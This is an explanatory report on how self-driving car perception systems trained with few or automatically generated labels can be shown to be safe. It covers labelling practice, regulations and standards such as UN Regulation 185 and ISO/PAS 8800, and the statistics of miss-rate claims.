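# Safety evidence for self-driving car perception trained with few or noisy labels

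## How a car's perception is trained, and what labels are for

Perception is the part of a self-driving car that turns sensor data into a description of the car's surroundings, including where the pedestrians, vehicles and road are and how far away everything is. Neural networks now do most of this work. Developers train them on road recordings in which people have marked the right answers, then test them on other recordings marked the same way. Marking by hand is slow, so developers increasingly mark a small share of their recordings and let a model mark the rest, or leave the rest unmarked. This makes training cheaper, but it leaves fewer hand-marked recordings for the tests that provide evidence that the car is safe.

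An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. Every ADS has an operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developer intends it to drive.

### What perception delivers

The description comes in several forms. Detection finds objects, usually by drawing a box around each, and gives each a class such as pedestrian or truck. Segmentation gives a class to every pixel of an image or every point of a lidar scan, which suits things that fit badly into a box, especially the road surface. Depth estimation gives each pixel a distance from the camera, and tracking follows an object from one moment to the next. A newer form, occupancy, can do without a list of objects. *A Survey on Occupancy Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an occupancy network as one that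 divides the space around the car into a grid of small cubes and marks each as empty or filled. In a richer version, each cube also gets a class. Occupancy is useful because the network can mark the cubes filled by a sofa in the lane even if the list of classes doesn't include sofas.

Cameras, lidar and radar supply most of the data, and *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024) compares their strengths. Cameras record colour and texture, which the car needs for signs and traffic lights, but they work poorly in darkness, rain, fog and glare. Lidar measures distance with laser beams and builds a precise three-dimensional cloud of points, but the points become sparser with distance, and fog interferes with the beams. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and relative speed in almost any weather, though its picture is much coarser.

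Planning software uses this description to choose a path through drivable space that avoids fixed obstacles and the places moving ones will soon occupy (Chiaroni, Rahal and colleagues, 2019, *Self-supervised learning for autonomous vehicles perception*). The planner has no other information about the street, so if the detector misses a pedestrian and no other sensor makes up for it, the car will not brake for that person. A detector's miss rate is the share of real objects it fails to report. For pedestrians, it is probably the most important single number in this field, though it is a crude one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by four Bosch engineers (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), points out that mistaking a person for road is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck, but the standard penalty in training treats both mistakes alike.

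### How people label images and lidar scans

A label is a recorded answer attached to sensor data, such as a box around a pedestrian. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) describes a widely used collection of street images. Annotators outlined everything in 5,000 of the images with polygons, working from the back of the scene to the front so they traced each boundary only once. Each image took more than an hour and a half on average, including quality control. They outlined another 20,000 images more roughly, in under seven minutes each.

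Labels take longest to make, and leave the most uncertain, at night and in bad weather, when a developer would most like to know how the detector performs. For *MUSES*, Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to label 2,500 images, most of them taken at night or in rain, fog or snow. Annotators first worked from the image alone. In a second pass they could consult the lidar data, neighbouring frames and a recording of the same place in clear weather to correct mistakes and fill gaps. Brödermann and colleagues report that the work took 11,827 hours, or 4.6 hours per image. The instructions were to mark a pixel as unknown when the annotator could not tell what it showed.

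Annotators label a lidar scan by fitting three-dimensional boxes around objects. In the procedure described in *Towards Visual Query Localization in the 3D World* (2026), the annotator sketches a rough box around the target, tightens it in views along three perpendicular directions, and then checks it against the camera image, onto which the software projects the box. A laser hits only the surfaces that face it, so the annotator often has to guess where the far side of the box should be. When annotators can make out only a fraction of an object, they typically use a standard size, according to *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026).

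Labelling one vehicle with a 3D box took 67 to 70 seconds on average in *ToosiCubix* (2025), which obtains the box from parts, such as wheels, that people mark in a single camera image. The hand-labelled training frames in *4DLidarOpen* (2026), a lidar dataset, contain an average of 69 labelled objects each. At 67 seconds per object, labelling one frame from scratch would take about an hour and a quarter. Annotators usually don't label every frame from scratch, because successive frames show nearly the same street. In *KITTI-360* (2021), annotators labelled a stretch of about 240 frames once, in 3D, in roughly three hours, or about 45 seconds per frame.

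Liu and colleagues put the labelling of the whole nuScenes dataset, a standard driving collection, at about 7,937 hours and 100,000 US dollars, but name no source for either figure. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AmodalBox*, labelled the 700 training scenes of nuScenes automatically in about 50 hours on four graphics processors. The two figures cover different shares of the dataset, and the boxes may differ in quality, but the gap explains why the industry is moving towards automatic labelling. Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues (2026) write in *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* that human labelling becomes prohibitively expensive at the scale of a whole fleet of cars, leaving automatic labelling as the only option.

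### Training with few labels

From here on, this report uses an invented example of a developer who trains a pedestrian detector on 10,000 hand-labelled camera frames and one million unlabelled ones. Suppose that a frame shows five pedestrians on average and that drawing a box around each takes a minute. The 10,000 frames then take about 830 hours to label. Labelling the other million would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for around 45 people, so the developer decides against it.

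Supervised learning trains a network only on labelled examples, so it would use just the 10,000 labelled frames. Semi-supervised learning also uses the million unlabelled frames, often by having one model label them and training a second model on the result. A label made by a model instead of a person is an automatic label, usually called a pseudo-label when it is used to train another model. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data themselves. The developer hides parts of each frame, trains the network to fill them in, and then adapts it to detect pedestrians using the 10,000 labelled frames. Weak supervision uses cheaper labels that are less precise than the required output, such as a single click on each pedestrian when the detector must produce a box.

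The developer might also start with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, Sathyam and Li (2025), both at the robotaxi company Zoox, expect such models to need fewer task-specific labels and to cope better with unfamiliar scenes. They also list failures on data unlike the training data among the unsolved problems. Older texts use some of these terms differently. For instance, Chiaroni and colleagues call a system self-supervised when another sensor or algorithm produces its labels, which is automatic labelling in the sense used above.

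All large sets of labels contain errors, or label noise, and the kind of error matters as much as the number. Random noise is unrelated to the scene, as when an annotator's hand slips. Systematic noise recurs in the same kind of scene. Justo Miro and colleagues found systematic noise in public datasets, where some boxes were as much as 2.5 metres from the object's true position, and the errors were worst for fast-moving objects. A rotating lidar typically takes a tenth of a second to complete a sweep, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels three metres, and the annotators had apparently fitted boxes to the points without allowing for this movement. Automatic labelling also makes systematic errors. For example, *OpenBox* (2025) often misses objects in bad weather, gets the size of pedestrians and cyclists wrong because their shape changes as they move, and places boxes less precisely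 at long range.

Random labeling errors tend to cancel out over many examples, but a network can learn systematic errors as if they were part of the task. If the model that labels the invented developer's million frames tends to miss people in dark clothing at night, its labels will train the second model to treat such people as background.

### The jobs a label does

The most familiar use of labels is in training. The network produces an answer, and the training procedure compares it with the label and adjusts the network's internal numbers according to the difference. A few wrong labels among many do limited harm at this stage. Abrecht and colleagues remark that a little noise in training may help a network to generalise.

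Developers also use labels to choose between models. The invented developer will train dozens of versions of its detector, compare them on labelled frames that it kept out of training, and choose one. It will probably use the same frames for calibration, which means making the detector's stated confidence match how often it is right. For example, about 90 per cent of the detections made with 90 per cent confidence should be real pedestrians. After that, the frames are no longer a fair test, because the developer chose the version that did well on them and its score there overstates how well it performs.

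Testing therefore requires a fresh set of data, whose labels are the reference labels. Engineers often call them ground truth, though they can be wrong. Keeping the test set independent of the training set is difficult because two frames from the same drive may be almost identical. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the detector can score well by memory. Abrecht and colleagues note that Cityscapes guards against this by assigning each city to only one set.

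The last use of labels is to check perception once the car is on the road, where new data arrives unlabelled. The developer can install a runtime monitor, which warns when perception may be wrong as the car drives, but the developer needs labelled examples of failure to show that the monitor warns at the right moments. The developer can also collect recordings from the fleet and have people label a sample. According to Abrecht and colleagues, ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, requires monitoring in the field because streets change. They give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw. Many detection datasets contain none, and a detector trained on such data would generally report the rider as a pedestrian. This kind of difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift, and developers cannot detect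 it with old reference labels.

A shortage of labels in training is a different problem from a shortage in testing. Schwarzkopf and colleagues distinguish a "data problem", where nobody can build a capable model for lack of training data, from an "evaluation problem", where the model exists but nobody can measure it conclusively. They consider it a common and serious mistake to respond to an evaluation problem with more data of the kind used for training. They publish carefully hand-labelled test sets, so they have an interest in this argument, but it holds regardless of that interest. A substitute for training labels is acceptable if the resulting detector works well, which can be checked against test labels. If another model's output replaces those test labels, the test only measures how far the two models agree.

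Suppose the test frames for the invented detector contain 1,000 pedestrians, and the developer has a model label them to save money. The model misses 50, all in dark clothing at night. The detector was trained on the same model's labels and misses the same 50. Measured against the automatic labels, it finds all 950 labelled pedestrians, a miss rate of zero. Its true miss rate is 5 per cent, and it may be close to 100 per cent for people in dark clothing at night.

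Dataset makers seem to know this. *4DLidarOpen* has 2,000 automatically labelled scenarios for training, covering nearly eleven hours of driving, and 167 labelled by people. Human annotators labelled the entire validation set, which has only 58 scenarios covering three and a half kilometres and about eleven minutes of driving. The validation set contains 439,675 labelled objects, but this total counts the same object, such as a parked van, again in each frame where it is labelled.

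Human labelling can also weaken a test by leaving out hard cases. Annotators for *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a benchmark for roadside lidar sensors, could not reliably determine an object's position and extent from a single scan when it had fewer than 40 laser points on it. The final benchmark omits those frames. This is defensible, since a box that can't be placed reliably makes a poor reference. But a good score on the benchmark then doesn't show how well a system detects objects with so few points, which a car still has to avoid.

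### Why rare events stay scarce

Recording more driving does not easily solve the shortage of rare events, because they make up so little of it. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of unusual driving situations from the robotaxi company Waymo, software searched recordings for difficult and uncommon scenes. It kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent, which implies that the recordings covered nearly seven million miles. People then reviewed the selection and rejected most of it, leaving about 0.03 per cent of the original driving.

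Some arithmetic shows why size alone does not help. If an event occurs in a share p of all frames, and frames are independent of one another, the chance that a set of N frames contains no example at all is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np). For an event that turns up once in 10,000 frames, the invented developer's 10,000 labelled frames have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Move to a million frames and that event becomes common enough, with about a hundred examples. But for an event that turns up once in a million frames the chance of having none is 37 per cent again. A bigger dataset pushes the boundary outwards, and beyond the boundary there is always another set of events that it barely contains. (Real frames come in sequences and resemble their neighbours, so the true position is worse than the formula suggests.)

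Abrecht and colleagues warn that in driving, the events beyond the boundary may together pose a risk too large to ignore. The distribution can have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of events falls only slowly as they get stranger, and a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a frequent one with mild consequences.

A developer with few labels also has trouble finding rare cases to label. If one frame in 5,000 shows a person in a wheelchair, the invented developer has about two such frames with labels and about 200 without, and does not know which frames those 200 are. Someone could look through the million unlabelled frames to find them. A model could search instead, but it would most likely find the wheelchair users it already recognises and miss the ones it does not, which are the ones the developer needs.

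### Safety, robustness and explainability

Developers and critics often run these three words together, though each stands for a separate claim.

A safety claim covers the whole vehicle in a stated set of conditions. SAE, the engineering society whose definition the car industry commonly accepts, describes the operational design domain as the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", such as geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A detector that is safe enough for a motorway in daylight may be useless in a town at night. Risk combines how often something happens with how much harm it does, so an average accuracy score is not enough to establish safety. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a stop sign of a type that was missing from the network's training data. If the network mistakes it for a different sign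 that also orders drivers to stop, perception has failed but the car behaves correctly. Usually, though, such a mistake will make the car behave incorrectly. Safety evidence therefore has to include error rates within the domain for the objects that matter, and an account of what the rest of the car does when perception errs.

Robustness is the narrower claim that performance holds up when the input changes, whether through fog, a dirty lens, a new city or deliberate tampering. Developers test it by changing the input and measuring performance again. Some of these tests need no labels. For example, a developer can add artificial fog to an unlabelled frame and check whether the detections stay the same. This only measures consistency, so a detector that misses a pedestrian both with and without the fog would pass, and catching that error requires a label.

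Explainability is the claim that people can find out why the network gave the answer it did. Software can easily produce explanations, for example by highlighting the part of an image that supposedly counted most. It is harder to show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually determined the output. A low miss rate or good performance in fog is not evidence of faithfulness. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may describe a detector that should not be used on the road.

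A safety case has to bring such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Robustness and explainability support that argument. For instance, an explanation might show that the detector responds to a pedestrian and not to the zebra crossing she is walking on, which would be some reason to expect it to work where there is no crossing. Abrecht and colleagues observe that without such insight, evaluation consists mostly of statistical tests of a black box, which rely on reference labels.

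## What regulators and standards ask developers to show

The safety case is the core of the new international rules for self-driving cars. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body in which governments agree on common vehicle rules, voted for UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, both on automated driving systems. Both require a manufacturer to show, with evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. For a detector trained with few labels, it matters a lot whether anyone has to ask where the labels used in that evidence came from.

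### Two texts and their legal force

There are two texts because there are two treaties. Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 treaty, under which national authorities approve a type of vehicle before its maker may sell it, and members recognise one another's approvals. The United States, China and Canada have joined only the 1998 treaty, whose global technical regulations do not bind a country until it writes them into its own law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that members should start that process after a vote, and that a member that decides against adopting the text must give the forum its reasons in writing.

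Regulation No. 185 did not take effect with the June vote and will probably do so at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that this would take roughly one month, but the formal notice to the treaty's members, dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, and it takes effect on the day it is adopted. In *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, the UK Department for Transport also expects it to take effect in early 2027.

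### The duties on manufacturers

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft global regulation, describes the safety case as central to the regulation. The manufacturer must define its safety objectives, identify and address hazards, and show that it has validated the system for its operational design domain. It must also run a safety management system, a set of company procedures that governs safety from development through use on the road. Internal and external auditors check these procedures periodically.

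The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Because simulations can be inaccurate, the manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible and that it understands their limits. Authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and investigate and report safety-relevant events. The cars must also carry a data recorder from which authorities can retrieve data in a standard format.

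The requirements for driving itself are qualitative. The one closest to perception requires that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. It sets no distance at which the system must detect a pedestrian and no maximum miss rate. Sidley finds no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft, and no mandate for a particular technology. These omissions were deliberate. According to the session reports collected under UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

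An approach like this depends on how well authorities can assess an argument, and the instructions for doing so still need work. In September 2026 the UK submitted a list of inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues UN vehicle documents, some requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Governments are also drafting a guidance document to help authorities and manufacturers interpret the rules in the same way. According to the session reports under UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the document is on the World Forum's agenda for November 2026, with possible adoption in March 2027.

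### The competent and careful driver

Regulation No. 185's one general benchmark is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Department for Transport points out that this is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk, distracted and careless drivers.

It is much less clear how to measure the benchmark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers and suppliers, supported the global regulation but objected that the benchmark lacks objective measurement criteria. The draft defines neither the baseline nor how to demonstrate equivalence. The Alliance has an obvious interest in requirements that its members can certify themselves, but it seems right on this point. Members of the public had a similar difficulty in workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport. They readily described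 careful driving as a set of behaviours, but tended not to describe it in terms of statistics or outcomes.

Proposed wording for the UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would call the careful driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and let each manufacturer explain how it applies this comparator. Manufacturers could combine several methods, and none would be considered better by default.

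The benchmark is especially hard to apply to perception alone. The developer of the invented pedestrian detector would need to know how often a careful driver fails to notice a pedestrian in comparable scenes. Crash statistics don't give this figure, because drivers don't hit most of the pedestrians they overlook. So the developer will probably compare the whole car with a careful driver, and in the whole car, good braking or a second sensor can make up for a weak detector. This is a reasonable test of the car, but the car could meet the benchmark on average while the detector does badly on a small group of pedestrians.

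### What the UN rules leave open about data

Sidley's account of the global regulation includes no separate duty on training data, labels or explanations. NHTSA's outline of the draft has six headings, none of them about data for training or testing a network: general requirements, interactions with users, duties of the manufacturer, the testing environment, the safety case, and monitoring after deployment. During the drafting, in December 2025, the associations of suppliers and carmakers, CLEPA and OICA, filed a document titled "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence" (listed as *ADS*, 2025).

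An auditor can still examine labels under the general duties. If the invented developer claims a miss rate of 1 per cent in its safety case, an auditor may ask who labelled the test frames, how many labels a second person checked, and whether the model that labelled the training frames also helped label the test frames. A competent auditor might refuse to accept the claim until these questions are answered, but the auditor has to think of them first. An auditor in another country might accept the figure because the test set is large.

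According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the draft's provisions on simulation credibility extend in some cases to the qualifications of individual staff, which it considers excessive. An automatic labeller has a comparable role to a simulator, since it replaces a person's judgement about what was in the street with a model's, much as a simulator replaces the street itself with a model. Either can make a test result look better than it should, so it is hard to see why only the simulator should need its own proof of credibility.

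Monitoring on the road is of limited help because it can miss perception failures. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators, which track how safely an automated driving system operates. These indicators cover outcomes such as crashes and warning signs such as near misses. The researchers used recordings of ordinary driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the distance to the road user ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1. Both indicators depend on the position of the other road user. If the hypothetical detector misses a pedestrian and no other sensor finds her, the car cannot calculate her distance and would record a near miss as an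 ordinary trip. Finding such events requires an independent source, such as a person who reviews the recordings.

Carmakers often buy driving systems from suppliers, and a carmaker that never saw its supplier's labelling records would struggle to defend a safety case that relies on them. The UK has suggested that authorities could approve such a system separately from the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the UK paper lists fewer repeated assessments among the benefits and possible withholding of information among the challenges.

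### Unfinished UN work on AI

The World Forum has discussed AI separately for several years and has so far produced guidance. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) began as a draft resolution, but governments and industry disagreed about its status, and the forum adopted it under this more modest title. It recommends that developers validate AI systems before deployment and that software updates not significantly change certified functions without recertification.

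An AI group is now writing a longer reference document. The forum extended the group's mandate by a year, and the formal text is due in June 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an August 2026 draft covers risks in specification, data management, training, verification and operation, and lists practices for managing them, many taken from industry standards.

Under the group's approach, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a car's safety systems do not keep learning in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which the developer must verify, validate and assess again before sending it to cars. If the hypothetical developer improves its automatic labeller, relabels the million frames and trains a new detector, its old test results describe a model it no longer uses. The new training labels cost almost nothing, but the developer needs trustworthy reference labels to show that the new detector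 can still do everything the old one could.

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. The *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, from WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, went before the UN group on automated driving in September 2025. As guidance, it would not bind manufacturers even if governments adopted it.

In October 2026 the Netherlands instead proposed regulating company procedures through an AI management system that would cover the data lifecycle, model development, verification, model changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would then need neither AI test procedures for each product nor a new approval for each model update. This is compatible with the rule on retraining if the manufacturer repeats the validation itself and the authority only audits how it does so. The authority would then rely heavily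 on the audit, even though a company with an excellent labelling procedure can still misidentify every pedestrian in dark clothing.

Japan has raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan notes that such systems may respond more flexibly and depend less on detailed maps. Its concerns are that their decisions may be hard to understand, that reproducibility is poor, and that the causes of an accident may be hard to find. Japan proposes to identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the rules. End-to-end systems also complicate the role of labels, because a developer can train one largely on recordings of human driving, and the finished model may never output a list of pedestrians to compare with reference labels.

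### Law in the EU, China, Britain and the United States

The EU has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve these vehicles and, like the UN texts, relies on a safety management system, an audit, tests and reporting from the road. As adopted in 2022, it also requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, but the manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice. According to a European Commission (2025) legislative proposal, EU law incorporates UN regulations as requirements for approval or as alternatives to its own rules.

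The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating labels, but it largely exempts cars. Article 10, which covers data for high-risk AI systems, explicitly mentions annotation and labelling. It requires datasets for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". However, Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 10. The Act instead amends those laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules on AI safety components in vehicles. A carmaker whose test labels are full of mistakes would therefore not breach Article 10, though the Commission could later add a similar duty to vehicle law.

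China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, covers self-driving systems that may ask a person to take over (Level 3) and those that need no such person within their domain (Level 4). China published it on 30 July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs says it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. In a session reported under UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China's representative said that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs highlights the provisions on how the car should behave when something goes wrong. For example, if the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car should try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, or at least within its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

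Great Britain is building a system with several stages under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Type approval covers the technical requirements, a separate authorisation covers whether the car can drive safely and legally by itself, and regulators monitor it afterwards. Under the Act, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In its June 2026 consultation, the Department for Transport proposed setting the standard no higher than that level, partly to stay in line with the UN regulation. Industry respondents had told it that nobody could define or measure a higher standard. The same objection may apply to the lower standard, given the Alliance's complaint about the UN benchmark.

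In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve vehicles before sale. The law requires those standards to be objective. The United States voted for the global regulation, but Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the text into American law. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes separate work on performance requirements for automated driving, which the agency began in March 2026. Those requirements and their test procedures will also have to be objective. Companies are already legally required to report certain crashes.

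GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. The possible chapters include safety management, the safety case, and verification and validation. Another is on data monitoring, reporting and governance. Judging by its title, that chapter is more likely to cover data from cars in use than training labels, though a draft could include both.

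### What the voluntary standards add

The four main industry standards are not laws, and a developer has to follow one only if a regulation or contract requires it. But they shape what engineers and auditors regard as good work, and they cover perception in much more detail than the laws do.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a processor that fails or software that does not do what its designers specified. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. For the highest rating, the standard suggests a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. This target does not cover cases where the hardware works correctly but the network fails to detect a pedestrian.

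ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the conditions it meets. A detector that misses people in dark clothing is one example. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and try to reduce the set of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it leaves the developer to decide how much labelled data that evidence takes.

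ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a form that ISO uses to publish guidance quickly, before it has a full standard. The two parts most relevant here cover how developers derive safety requirements for an AI component and manage a dataset over its lifetime.

The first part starts from a requirement on the car, such as braking for a pedestrian in its path. The developer has to turn this into a testable requirement on the network, for instance that the detector reports every pedestrian within 60 metres in at least a stated share of frames, by day and by night, including people who are partly hidden. This is hard because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, which is why developers use a neural network. The examples in the dataset therefore become part of the specification. If the labels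 leave out people in wheelchairs, the specification in effect leaves them out too.

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset almost like engineered hardware, with its own lifecycle. The developer first derives requirements for the data from the safety requirements. For a hypothetical pedestrian detector, these might include a minimum number of pedestrians in dark clothing at night, and a rule that frames from the same drive can't appear in both the training set and the test set. The developer then analyses how faults in the data could lead to harm. An obvious source of such faults would be an automatic labeller that misses the same people the detector misses.

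Next the developer designs the dataset, which includes choosing sensors and recording locations and writing instructions for annotators, such as when to draw a box around someone half hidden by a van. The developer then collects and labels the data and checks it against the requirements. This check might involve having people relabel a random sample and counting the errors separately for day and night, because a single average could hide a high error rate in one of them.

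In validation, the developer checks whether the dataset suits its purpose. A dataset can meet all its requirements and still fail validation if the requirements have a gap. For example, requirements written before electric scooters appeared would not cover them. The last stage is maintenance, in which the developer corrects faults, adds new kinds of scene and keeps track of which model used which version of the data.

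This lifecycle is probably the most useful part of the four standards for a developer with few labels. It covers both training and test data, and it requires the developer to explain where its labels came from before relying on them. It doesn't forbid automatic labels, so the developer could use them for the million training frames and spend the money saved on careful human labels for the test set. AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe, has a broadly similar sequence of steps, from requirements through data to verification.

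UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists many topics that a safety case must address, including machine learning and its data, and calls for an independent assessment of the case. The lists are most useful for catching omissions, such as a developer's failure to consider errors in its reference labels. But UL 4600 sets no minimum performance level, so a case can discuss label errors at length and still leave the assessor to judge how many are too many.

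### No threshold for labels or explanations

None of the four standards sets a minimum number of labels, a maximum rate of label errors or a required quality of explanation. The AI Act's test for data is qualitative. The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ is for deaths per hour, and ISO 26262's hardware target is for component failures. To convert deaths per hour into a number of labelled frames, a developer would have to estimate how often the car meets pedestrians, how many consecutive frames it must miss them in before a collision becomes likely, and how often another sensor compensates for those misses.

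There is a decent reason for leaving out numerical thresholds for labels. Suppose a regulator allowed errors in 1 per cent of reference labels, and a test set contained 20,000 pedestrians, 200 of them in dark clothing at night. An automatic labeller could miss all 200 and still satisfy the rule. A minimum number of labels would be even easier to meet, since a model can produce a million labels in a weekend. A sensible threshold would have to apply separately to each important kind of pedestrian and scene, and the important kinds differ between a motorway lorry and a city taxi.

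Explanations are also hard to assess because people disagree about what to measure. In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, uses an ISO definition of explainability: a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. An explanation can be clear without accurately describing how the system reached its result, so a regulator who scored explanations by asking people how clear they were would reward clarity rather than accuracy.

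Leaving everything to the developer, however, lets two companies make the same claim about their detectors on the basis of very different labels, and authorities have no agreed threshold for rejecting the claim with weaker support.

### Whether AI needs rules of its own

Carmakers mostly want regulators not to dictate how they develop their systems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that a rule should define the safety outcome and let manufacturers find the best way to reach it. It says rules about internal processes set no minimum level of safety and depend on the judgement of whoever applies them. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators rather than carmakers, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. The argument has some force for labelling. A rule written in 2016 might well have required human labels for all training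 data. It would have made later training methods illegal without making anyone safer, as long as good tests could have caught a bad detector.

The ITF, whose report draws on an expert meeting in 2023, takes the opposite view. It argues that neither the existing rules for vehicles nor those for drivers fit a machine that makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from a person. It doubts that tests alone are enough, because manufacturers can tune a system to scenarios they know in advance, and rare cases are hard to test with so little data. It therefore wants authorities, or third parties they have vetted, to be able to check how a company collects and processes its data. It also wants data handling to make it possible to find biases, quality problems and human errors, and AI systems to provide explanations of how particular inputs led to particular decisions.

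The ITF acknowledges that most people with the skills to do such checks work in the private sector, which is an obstacle to its proposal. A badly staffed authority that inspects datasets could give false assurance.

Much of the disagreement is about whether performance tests can reveal the effects of bad data. They often can when the errors are in the training labels, which supports the industry's position, but a test cannot reveal errors in its own reference labels. A rule on how independent and accurate reference labels must be would therefore be part of measuring performance, and manufacturers could still train their networks however they like. American crash standards already work this way, specifying the test dummy in great detail and leaving the design of the car to its maker.

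Explanations are harder to fit into this compromise. Regulators have no standard test for them, as they do for crash protection, so a legal duty to explain would depend on an auditor's opinion of whether an explanation was good enough. The case for such a duty is strongest after an accident, when investigators need to know why the car acted as it did and earlier test scores are of little help.

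## Statistical theory: how many labels a safety claim needs

Regulators and standards set no minimum number of labels, but a developer who wants to claim a particular miss rate can calculate one. The simplest case is a test in which the detector misses nobody. Suppose its true miss rate is p, and the test contains n pedestrians drawn independently from the streets where the car will drive. When p is small, the chance that the detector finds all of them is roughly e^(−np). At 95 per cent confidence, the developer can rule out any value of p that would make this result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3, so the test rules out miss rates above about 3/n. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer therefore needs about 30,000 labelled pedestrians with no misses.

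One miss raises the 3 to 4.74, and two raise it to 6.30. With one miss among 30,000 pedestrians, the developer can claim a miss rate of only about 1 in 6,300, and would need more than 47,000 pedestrians, with no further misses, to claim 1 in 10,000. A detector also has to be much better than the claimed rate to have a decent chance of passing. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the claim allows, it has only a 22 per cent chance of missing none of 30,000 pedestrians. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74 per cent.

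This makes it tempting to keep trying new versions on the same test until one passes. If twenty versions each missed exactly 1 in 10,000 and their results were independent, the chance of at least one clean result would be 64 per cent. Versions of one detector tend to miss the same people, so the real chance is lower, but still well above the 5 per cent the developer would report.

### Many frames of the same person

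At a minute per box, 30,000 labels take 500 hours, which is feasible. The calculation requires each label to be of an independent pedestrian. The developer's 10,000 hand-labelled frames contain 50,000 boxes but far fewer independent pedestrians, because a camera records the same person many times as the car approaches. The frames would therefore fall far short even if none had been used for training.

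If each person appears in m frames, and the detector's results in any two of those frames have correlation r, the variance of the average over all frames is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the frames were independent. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. With 30 frames per person and a correlation of 0.9, it is 1 + 29 × 0.9 = 27.1, so the 30,000 boxes, which show 1,000 people, carry about as much information as 1,100 independent examples. With no misses, they would support a miss rate below about 1 in 370.

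Recording the same people for longer hardly helps, because as m grows, each person's frames approach the value of 1/r independent examples, which is 1.1 here. The developer also can't estimate r from a test without misses, because the outcomes don't vary. The cautious choice is to set r to 1 and count each person once. The design effect strictly applies to variances, so using it in the zero-miss bound is an approximation.

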